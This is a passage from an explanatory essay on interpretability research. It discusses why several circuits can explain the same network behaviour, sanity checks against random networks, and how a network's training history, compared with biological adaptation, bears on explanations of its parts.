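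Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to fit many tasks into the same weights. But multiple explanations still fit a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked.

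Preferring the smallest circuit could not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should rule out a completely different account of how the network works.

### Rival neurons in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. The study started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" when a group of 18 neurons was removed. The demonstration shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether others would have done as well.

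Yavuz tested three smaller models on questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to get from the film to Simba, then to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did.

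Changing the answer rarely required the full group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for the intermediate one. Non-overlapping alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of the 13 cases with a margin of 4 or more. This pattern needs checking before anyone relies on it, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the results and because margins differ between questions.

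Adding up the neurons' separate effects would produce much the same pattern, and the effects did roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons are enough to change the answer, and the group contains four separate sets of three. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap. The mechanism could be the same in both cases, so whether a group of neurons looks unique depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

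In the same study, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This usual comparison with random neurons can't show whether the selected neurons hold knowledge about capitals or supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on. A second test showed that they supply a constant signal. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because the activations were almost the same for every question. There was no evidence that the neurons carry anything about Paris in particular.

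Yavuz tested small models, and only subsets of neurons that had already been selected, not whole circuits. For complete circuits, Yavuz cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models.

### Rival circuits from rival settings

Settings other than the ablation method can also change which circuit a researcher finds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often such choices lead to different circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small. The study crossed six methods of finding circuits with seven ways of ablating, four faithfulness measures and several other choices, all taken from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required threshold. Mahale publicly committed to the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which is unusual in this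 field and makes the results harder to dismiss as selective.

A typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, covering which layers are mainly responsible and whether the circuit is compact or spread out. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, attributed the behaviour to a spread-out circuit in the early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5%, to a compact circuit in the late layers.

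Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Randomly drawn circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the circuits found by the searches agreed more often than chance would predict. Using a single faithfulness measure only reduced the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%.

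Perhaps the circuits differ on paper but all do the same thing. Mahale reports that earlier work by Bayat Makou and colleagues found just this when they varied the input text: circuits with different parts carried out the same computation. To check, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, which sounds like a fair amount until one works out how often they would agree by luck. Two circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts, with no relation between them, are both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so they agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that subtracts this kind of luck:

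kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and for these circuits it was 0.015. In this experiment, the circuits were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The two studies needn't conflict, because one varied the inputs and the other varied the method of analysis.

The low kappa is less interesting for the smallest and largest circuits, however. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size were right on about 51% of prompts. These are bad circuits, even though published settings produced them. The largest circuits were right on about 95% of prompts and agreed with each other on 92%. Their kappa was still close to zero, but only because their few mistakes fell on different prompts.

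Mahale's study shows that current practice doesn't reliably lead two careful people to the same explanation. It doesn't show that thousands of equally good explanations exist for one behaviour, which strict non-identifiability would require. The study covers one model and one task, and a planned repeat on a second model had not been run when the paper came out.

### Explanations of untrained networks

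A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method produces as convincing an explanation for a random network as for a trained one, then its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the structure the explanation describes.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some widely used methods still produced very similar maps, so those maps reflected the image more than anything the classifier had learned.

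Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features instead of predicting a block's output. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept. There are tens of thousands of features, so another language model describes each one, and the description is scored on how well it predicts where the feature is active.

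For Pythia models (a family of open language models with public checkpoints), these scores were often similar whether the transformer was trained or random. The scores did drop to near chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers as input, so the measure does detect that the network treats the same word in the same way each time, but a random network also does this.

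There is a simple mathematical reason why a random network might still have readable features. Suppose the input x to a layer is a mix of a few active concepts, x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of concepts that is mostly zeros and D holds a direction for each concept. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

After the multiplication, the same few concepts are still active and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can look for them much as it could before. Real layers also include nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, random networks with such steps kept this sparse structure and perhaps even strengthened it, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters in transformers.

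A description of a feature in a random network can therefore be true. If a feature is active only on the word "serendipitous", the mechanism claim is correct, but the origin claim, that the model learned this feature because it was useful for predicting text, is false.

Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Features in random transformers tended to be active on one or a few specific words at every depth, while those in the later layers of trained transformers were active on a wider range of words, as would be expected if they represented something more abstract. The gap in scores was also clearer for small models, and they cite earlier work on one-layer transformers and chess models in which trained networks clearly scored better than random ones. Their results are a reason for caution about averaged scores, but they say that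 autoencoders may still find learned features.

A second test randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model it explains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze those parts at random values and trained only the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

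The version that matched full training on interpretability is less random than it sounds, though. Each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. This is a lot in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, where unrelated directions have a similarity near zero, so this version can learn a good deal.

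Korznikov and colleagues provide firmer evidence from an experiment with artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43%. So a set of features can rebuild the activations fairly well without being the set that generated them. Biderman and colleagues also cite work in which autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights learned different features from the same data.

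For circuits, the closest equivalent is the work on masks that make random image networks perform well by switching off some of their weights. The weights haven't been trained, but researchers search for the mask, and the solution comes from that search. Even a network with only 1,000 weights has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible masks. A circuit search in a trained model is also a search over masks, which is why pruning can find circuits for rules that the model doesn't follow. Comparing a discovered circuit with random circuits of the same size is a weak control, because the random ones haven't been optimised. It would be fairer to run the same search on the same network with random weights and see how high the score gets.

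### When the map does the work

The most extreme result of this kind concerns the interchange interventions described above. Researchers don't usually expect a variable such as "A and B" to sit in particular neurons, so they first pass a layer's activations through an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites them in new coordinates, and look for the variable there. They replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from another run, reverse the map and let the network finish running. They train the map so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

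Most work restricts the map to rotations and similar linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction, and proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof needs some further assumptions, which they consider reasonable:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
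- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activation leads to that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

Under these conditions, the map can serve as a lookup table. The activations identify the input exactly, so for each swap the map can supply an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to pass information along.

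This also works in practice, even for networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the names task that first determines the order of the two names. With a sufficiently complex map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models with 100% accuracy at every size they tried. The largest, with 410 million parameters, only started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Oddly, the two smallest models matched the algorithm less well after training than before.

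Two controls reduce this problem. The first is to use only linear maps, which did not reach near-perfect accuracy on the random model. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, which fits the idea that they find something the model has learned. However, Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The second control is to test the map on names it never saw in training. The complex map failed this test, as a lookup table would. A perfect score on familiar names therefore means little unless the map also works on new names, but a map that generalises could still have learned the task on its own.

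### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict what a model will do and change it when they need to, even if a second explanation does the same. Physicists, for example, use both Newton's forces and Lagrange's energy functions to describe the same pendulum. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and describe a dispute in which it came up. Makelov and colleagues had warned that some interventions work by activating pathways that are normally dormant, so the resulting explanation misdescribes the model. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that people can still use explanations from their method to predict and control behaviour.

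This is a good answer for some purposes. The groups of neurons in Yavuz's experiments had very similar effects when the same question was worded differently, so someone who only wants to change the answer to that question doesn't need to know whether another group would also work. But the neurons, which Yavuz selected using that question, had little effect on other two-step questions.

The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because the two descriptions of a pendulum agree on every experiment, while rival circuits are only known to agree on the inputs and interventions that someone has tried. For example, the two XOR networks give the same outputs on the four inputs in the table, but for A = 0.5 and B = 0.5, the OR/AND network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

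Rival explanations can also recommend different changes. An engineer who believes that a behaviour comes from the early layers will edit different weights from one who believes it comes from the late layers, and at least one of those edits will probably not work as intended. The pragmatic reply therefore holds only for the inputs and edits that researchers have checked. A safety claim about untested situations may depend entirely on which explanation is right.

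Predicting a network's behaviour accurately helps even less to explain why training produced a mechanism. Suppose a network computes XOR. If it uses the OR/AND method, it might first have learned "A or B", which is right on three of the four inputs, and later added "A and B" to fix the exception. If it uses the difference method, it might first have learned "A and not B", which is also right on three of the four, and later added the other half. Both histories are plausible and end with the same truth table, so better predictions on those four inputs can't distinguish them, but a checkpoint from the middle of training might.

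## What can a finished network hide about how its parts arose?

Naomi Saphra made the general case for looking at such checkpoints in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She uses "creationism" to describe methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She compares them to old beliefs about the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans saw nesting birds feed a cuckoo chick more eagerly than their own and thought the birds were generous hosts. The birds do feed the chick, but they are being tricked, which is hard to see without considering how the cuckoo evolved.

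In one of Saphra's examples, words that are close together in a sentence's syntax tree, a diagram of which words belong with which, also tend to have similar representations inside a language model. This suggests that the model groups words by grammar, but "football" and "match" could have similar representations just because they often occur together. Both explanations fit the finished model, but evidence from training supports the grammatical one. Early in training, models mostly represent local information, and they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases. Saphra says this makes her more confident in the grammatical explanation, though only for some language models.

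She also concedes that many claims can be supported without studying training. For example, a finished model is enough to show that a neuron activates on a certain property of the text. Researchers also can't establish causes just by observing training. They have to intervene, just as researchers who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. She proposes repeating on several earlier checkpoints whatever analysis was done on the finished model. She says this takes very little extra work, which is true for open model families such as Pythia. It is often impossible for commercial models because, as she told Quanta Magazine, companies rarely give outsiders intermediate checkpoints.

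### Four histories behind a finished part

A vestige is a structure that was useful earlier in training and remains after it stops being useful, like the human tailbone. Language models could plausibly contain vestiges. Early in training they behave much like tables of which word tends to follow which, and linguistic patterns appear later, so parts that formed in the early stage may no longer be useful.

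If a vestige is isolated, ablating it changes nothing. A researcher can conclude that the finished model doesn't use it, but not that it never did anything. Saphra's later essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes a worse case, in which the vestige has become entangled with the rest of the network. Suppose an old attention head still adds 3 to the score of a wrong word, and a newer head subtracts 3, so the two cancel out. Removing only the newer head raises the wrong word's score by 3. The newer head therefore looks essential to the task, although it only cancels the effect of a leftover.

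One might expect training to clear such leftovers away, but gradient descent has no step that deletes unused parts. The nearest thing is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. In decoupled weight decay, the shrinking is separate from the correction that comes from the loss. If the loss ignores a weight, only the shrinking is left:

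new weight = old weight × (1 − ηλ)

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, each step removes one millionth of the weight. After 300,000 steps, the share that remains is

(1 − 0.000001)^300,000 ≈ e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74

So about 74% of the weight remains, and a structure whose output depends on the product of two such weights keeps about 55% of its strength. With λ = 0.1, only 5% of each weight would remain. In real runs, the step size usually falls towards the end, which slows the decay. But almost every weight matters for some text, so later updates may overwrite an old structure long before it fades. Still, a structure's presence at the end of training does not prove that the network uses it.

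A structure can also matter because a later one depended on it. Animals needed to sense light before they could evolve a complex eye, and webbing may have served for gliding before there were wings. In a network, the earlier structure may be unused or gone by the end of training. Ablating it then has no effect or is impossible, so the researcher concludes that it was unimportant, even though training would not have reached the same solution without it. Saphra mentions one such hypothesis, the information bottleneck, in which networks first memorise their inputs and later keep only what is relevant to the output. The memorised information would be useless on new data, but the network would need it to reach the final representation.

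Competition between structures misleads in the opposite direction, by making a circuit look necessary when the network could have learned the task without it. Suppose two circuits could each handle a task and one gets ahead early. Once it predicts the right answer, little error remains, so the gradient barely changes the other circuit. Ablating the first circuit after training destroys performance, but this doesn't show that the network needed that circuit to learn the task. If it had been missing from the start, the other circuit might have done just as well or, as with the class-specific neurons in image classifiers, the network might have done better. Ablation removes a circuit after the rest of the network has adapted to it, so it can't show what would have developed in its place.

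The fourth possibility is a spandrel, a structure that arose as a side effect and was never useful in itself. If nothing depends on it, ablation correctly shows no effect, and the researchers most likely to be misled are those who find a readable pattern and never run the ablation. If later parts have come to use the spandrel, ablating it does damage. The mechanism claim that the network uses the structure is then correct, but the claim that training produced it for this use is false.

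### What biologists learned about such explanations

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, took the word "spandrel" from architecture, where it means the tapering triangular space between two arches that meet at a right angle. Any dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four arches, and each of its four spandrels has a mosaic of an evangelist above a man who represents a biblical river. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the builders made the spaces for them.

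Gould and Lewontin criticised the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as something natural selection built for a purpose. They objected above all to the standard of evidence for these explanations. In one study, a biologist put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the dummy and their own mates much less on the later visits. He reasoned that a male has less need to guard against rivals once the eggs exist. Gould and Lewontin point out that the males might have recognised the dummy, and that he could have checked by showing it for the first time after the eggs were laid. When others repeated the experiment with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. These researchers proposed a new adaptive story to explain the difference.

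Like the first bluebird study, a claim about how a circuit arose is often plausible and fits what the researcher saw, but nobody has run the control.

Gould and Lewontin also ask what counts as a trait. The human chin forms where two growth regions of the jaw interact, and biologists who treated it as a single object got its origin wrong. A circuit is likewise a part that a researcher has marked out, and if its boundaries are arbitrary, there may be no single reason why training produced it.

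Queller (1995) calls Gould and Lewontin's paper a manifesto and a "rhetorical masterpiece", and says that several biologists have effectively answered its arguments against adaptationism. Gould and Lewontin regard selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, and their argument gives no reason to think that most structures in a network are spandrels. Their narrower point, that a structure's current usefulness is weak evidence about its origin, does apply to networks.

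The phrase "ultimate cause", which Biderman and colleagues apply to training, goes back to the biologist Ernst Mayr. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that the warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter, and that warblers had evolved genes that make them respond to such cues. A screech owl nesting nearby does not migrate because it lacks those genes.

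The cold air and the lack of insects are compatible explanations, and Mayr thought that many heated disputes in biology came from treating such causes as rivals. He also noticed that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and that evolutionary biologists are asking the first. Fifty years later, *Cause and effect in biology revisited* found that his distinction between kinds of cause was still widely accepted and had both helped and harmed the field.

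In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, separated four questions about a behaviour: what causes it at the moment, how it develops during an individual's life, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. The first and third apply easily to networks, where the immediate cause of an output is the mechanism and the counterpart of survival value is whether a structure lowers the loss now. The second and fourth merge for a network trained from scratch, because it has only one history, whereas an animal has two, its own development and its species' evolution. A model trained further for a new purpose has something closer to two histories.

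Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction between two meanings of "function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains that, for Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. The heart pumps blood, which helps the body deliver oxygen. Larry Wright instead required that the part be there because of what it does, and Ruth Millikan tied function to natural selection. On accounts like hers, a heart pumps because earlier hearts that pumped helped their owners survive and reproduce. If function comes from selection, a heart with a hole in it that can no longer circulate enough blood still has its function but fails to perform it, whereas on Cummins's account it lacks that function.

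Allen and Bekoff (1994) conclude that biology needs both notions of function. Interpretability needs both too. "The function of this head is to copy the name" is a mechanism claim if it describes what the head contributes, and an origin claim if it means that the head exists because copying names lowered the loss.

### Saphra's grid of evidence

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* sorts evidence by whether it is observational, correlational or causal, and by whether it concerns a finished state or a development. The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that these markings work like a watermark, letting the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch. European scientists had assumed they were camouflage. The two entries marked "hypothetical" fill gaps in Saphra's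 example and are not hers.

| Evidence | Finished state | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The eggs are patterned, as camouflaged eggs would be | Egg patterns are more elaborate on continents where parasitic birds have a longer history |
| Correlational | The parasites' favourite hosts have more individual markings than other nesting birds | Hypothetical: across many species, patterns appear earlier where parasites arrived earlier |
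| Causal | Hypothetical: repaint an egg and see whether the bird throws it out | Host species that spread to islands without parasites gradually lose their markings |

The evidence from the continents is weaker than its place in the grid suggests. Saphra treats each continent as a checkpoint in the same arms race, but the continents have different birds with separate histories, so the comparison shows only a correlation. She also wrongly lists North America as having no birds that depend entirely on other species' nests. The cowbird is such a bird, and Mayr uses it as an example of a chick that a song sparrow or warbler might raise.

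The islands provide the best evidence, because the species stays the same and the suspected cause disappears. But they show what maintains the markings, which may differ from what first produced them. In a network, the two can easily differ. A structure may persist for the rest of training after it loses its use, as the weight-decay arithmetic shows. If researchers removed its benefit late in a run and the structure remained, that wouldn't rule out the benefit as a reason it first formed.

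Researchers can look for correlations between a network's parts and its abilities by training the same model several times with different random seeds and comparing the results. However, the finished models may vary too little to reveal anything. Saphra and her colleagues found this with attention heads that follow grammar. Comparing finished models showed no link between these heads and the models' ability, but tracking the models during training did.

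### What "training selected it" can mean

Natural selection acts on a population whose members differ and in which some leave more offspring than others, whereas gradient descent changes one set of weights. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), an attempt to bring many processes under one account of selection, describes a network in training as a single entity whose state changes a little at each step. The paper's simpler examples, such as a sieve or the extinction of species, involve populations in which some members survive and others don't.

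The comparison is still useful despite this difference. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) analysed evolutionary training, in which a program makes random changes to a network's weights and uses the loss to select which changes to keep. When the changes are small, the weights follow the same path on average as they would under noisy gradient descent. Random variation and selection can therefore lead to the same weights as a method that calculates gradients. The result covers simple mutation of weights, which leaves out much of biology.

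Chance also works differently in evolution and gradient descent. According to Gould and Lewontin, a new mutation with a selective advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of ever spreading through a population. With an advantage of 1%, it disappears about 98 times out of 100. Gradient descent doesn't depend on lucky mutations surviving, because it calculates a slope for every weight at every step. But it uses only the slope at the current weights, so it doesn't push them toward a circuit that would help only once it is complete.

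When someone writes that training "selected" a circuit, they may mean any of five things, and each needs a different test.

| Possible meaning | A change to training that would test it |
|---|---|
| The circuit lowered the loss | Remove the examples on which it helps |
| It was easier to learn than its rivals | Give a rival a head start |
| A regulariser favoured it | Weaken or drop the regulariser |
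| The starting weights happened to favour it | Change only the starting weights |
| The order of the data favoured it | Shuffle the same data differently |

When two circuits lower the loss equally, as can happen, the loss can't explain why one formed and the other didn't, but ease of learning might. Saphra cites a study by Lovering and colleagues, who found that measuring how easily a feature can be read from a model at the start of training, together with analysing the training data, reveals more about the model's later performance than measuring it at the end.

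A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that rewards or penalises a chosen property, such as small weights. Some methods, such as weight decay and dropout, have a similar effect without adding a term. Wang and colleagues suggest that one such method, dropout, led to the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The role of starting weights resembles a case Gould and Lewontin describe in *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail. On windy, rocky coasts, its shells are almost always white, thick and squat. A shell can become white in two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection may explain why the shells have this form, but probably not why one island's snails reached it by a particular route.

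As a student, Saphra was training networks on informal social media text when the order of the data became an issue. A natural approach was to start with the more regular text of the *Wall Street Journal* and switch later. She told Quanta Magazine that a simple task early in training is "poison" when the model gets bigger, because the model can become locked into simple solutions. She was drawing on her experience with a project, not a controlled experiment.

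### Lower loss, but on which token?

Even the claim that a circuit lowered the loss is ambiguous, because a language model has a separate prediction error at every position in a text. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked why models compute features at one position that don't help predict the token that comes next. They split the gradient for a feature at a given position into three parts:

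total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from the error on the next token. The pre-cached part comes from errors on later tokens, because attention heads at later positions read information from this one. The shared part doesn't pass through this position's activations at the chosen layer, but it still affects them because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at position 40, training may cause the network to compute it at position 10 as well, where it is close to a spandrel, a by-product of training for something else.

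Rofin and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from random games. Some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next, yet the network represents them too. After training, they found the direction in the activations that represented each square's state. They then trained the network again with the same seed and data order, and measured at every step how much each part of the gradient pushed the activations towards their final form. The table gives the 95% intervals for the total over training.

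| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The other two parts were still enough for the network to learn these squares, though less reliably. Someone with only the finished network might wrongly conclude that these squares help it predict the next move, or dismiss them as noise.

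Rofin and colleagues also blocked the pre-cached part during training. Small models trained this way on children's stories ended with a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53, yet they represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as models trained normally. Pre-caching clearly helps models predict these stories, but they can learn simple grammar without it.

Retraining a large language model to do the same analysis would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used ablation for Gemma 2. They removed a feature at one position and compared how much this changed the model's later predictions with how much it changed the next one. The ratio approximates how strong the pre-cached signal is relative to the direct signal. This approximation holds only near the final weights, so it indicates which signal would act on the feature if training continued. A different signal may have first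 produced the feature.

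## What happens when a structure is suppressed during training?

The direct way to find out what a structure did earlier in training is to retrain the network and stop the structure from forming. Researchers usually do this with a regulariser that penalises the structure, so gradient descent has to find a solution without it. If the new network performs as well as the old one, it didn't need the structure to learn.

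Ablating a structure after training can't show what would have happened if it had been suppressed during training, because the rest of the network has already adapted to it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that an ablation that does no damage is also hard to interpret, because other neurons may hold the same information.

Researchers can also switch a regulariser on or off partway through training. This helps to separate histories that look alike in the finished network:

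| Role of the structure | Suppressed from the start | Suppressed only late |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses it throughout | Performance falls | Performance falls |
| It helps early and then lingers (a vestige) | Performance falls | Little change |
| It is a side effect (a spandrel) | Little change | Little change |
| It crowds out a better solution | Performance improves | Little change or a smaller gain |

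These patterns depend on the strong assumption that the regulariser affects only its target. Reversing the regulariser's sign promotes the structure instead. If the structure gives the network some ability, promoting it should make that ability appear sooner.

Experiments that suppress a structure during training were still rare in 2023. Two cases, one from image classifiers and one from a language model, best show what such experiments can and can't establish.

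### Neurons that respond to one class

A class-selective neuron in an image classifier responds much more strongly to one class of images, such as goldfish, than to the others. Such neurons are easy to label, so researchers often treated them as a guide to how the whole network works. A simple index measures how selective a neuron is:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on goldfish and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity index of 0.8. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A neuron that carries a little information about many classes has a low index, even though it may be useful.

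Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this index to test whether selective neurons matter more than others. They set neurons to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the damage was almost uncorrelated with selectivity (a correlation of 0.095). In one that classifies small photographs, removing a selective neuron tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428), though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, removing selective neurons was no worse than removing others.

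Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, made neurons less selective. Because batch normalisation usually helps networks perform well on new images, they suggested that selective neurons might even be harmful. But batch normalisation changes many other things, so this is weak evidence.

Later ablation studies had conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos describe one in which removing single neurons confirmed the result, but removing many together gave signs that selectivity helps. In another, removing selective neurons lowered accuracy on some classes, not always the ones the neurons responded to, and raised it on others, so overall accuracy often stayed the same.

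### Training without selective neurons

To get around the limits of ablation, Leavitt and Morcos put the index into the loss:

loss = prediction error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The regularisation term averages the selectivity index within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many neurons don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify inputs. For each setting, 20 networks were trained with different seeds.

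The main network was ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet. Without the regulariser, it had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.57% of test images correctly. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the regulariser. Accuracy fell further as the penalty grew stronger than this.

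The penalty did not improve accuracy in two other networks, but it did little harm. One kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2% when selectivity was close to zero. The other lost about 1% when selectivity fell to a tenth of its normal level. Promoting selectivity reduced accuracy far more. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward lowered accuracy, and with α = 5 it dropped to about 25%.

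But a network could keep the penalty low without giving up selectivity, because the penalty is computed from each neuron separately. Suppose one neuron computes 2 × cat + dog and another computes cat + 2 × dog, where "cat" and "dog" are signals for those two classes. If these are the only classes, each neuron has a selectivity of one third. Yet the next layer can double the first neuron and subtract the second, which gives 3 × cat, a perfectly selective signal. The selectivity index would then have fallen while the network still represented the classes selectively, an example of Goodhart's law during training.

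Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalised networks had simply moved their selectivity into mixtures of neurons. First, they compared the networks' activations using a method that ignores such mixing. At every penalty except the weakest, the penalised networks were less similar to ordinary networks than to each other. If they had only mixed their selective signals, the two similarities would have been equal. Second, they searched each network for the mixture of neurons with the highest selectivity. This maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, but it fell in the other layers as the penalty grew, so the selectivity there had not simply moved into mixtures. Both checks cover only simple weighted mixtures, so they can't rule out that the networks hid selectivity in a more complicated way.

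*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) concludes that a suppressed feature is hidden rather than deleted. It studies a network small enough for researchers to know exactly where each feature is. The network learns to compress 16 features into four numbers and rebuild them, and further training then suppresses one feature. Unlike the regulariser for selectivity, this suppression begins after the network has learned the feature. The main test tries to recover the feature from 4,096 new inputs. It counts false alarms as well as correct detections, because a detector that always answered "present" would otherwise get a perfect score.

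Suppressing selectivity may also have a drawback that doesn't show up in accuracy on ordinary images. In follow-up work, Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective networks coped better with natural distortions of an image but were easier to fool with deliberate manipulation.

### An early aid that lingers

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why selective neurons form at all if networks can do without them. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through all the training images).

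The network has four groups of layers. In the first three, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, fell over the next few and then settled at a lower level. In the last group, just before the output, it rose and stayed high. Checkpoints taken within the first epoch showed that the rise came after only about a fifth of the images.

Ranadive and colleagues then ablated neurons at different epochs. In the early and middle layers, removing selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, though this was less clear in one of the three groups. Removing random neurons did about the same damage throughout, and always more than removing selective ones. Selective neurons in these layers were therefore not the most important, even in the first epochs.

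The decisive experiment applied a strong penalty, α = −20, to the first three groups at different times:

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start onwards | Lower, with no full recovery by epoch 60 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Close to normal |
| During the first four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

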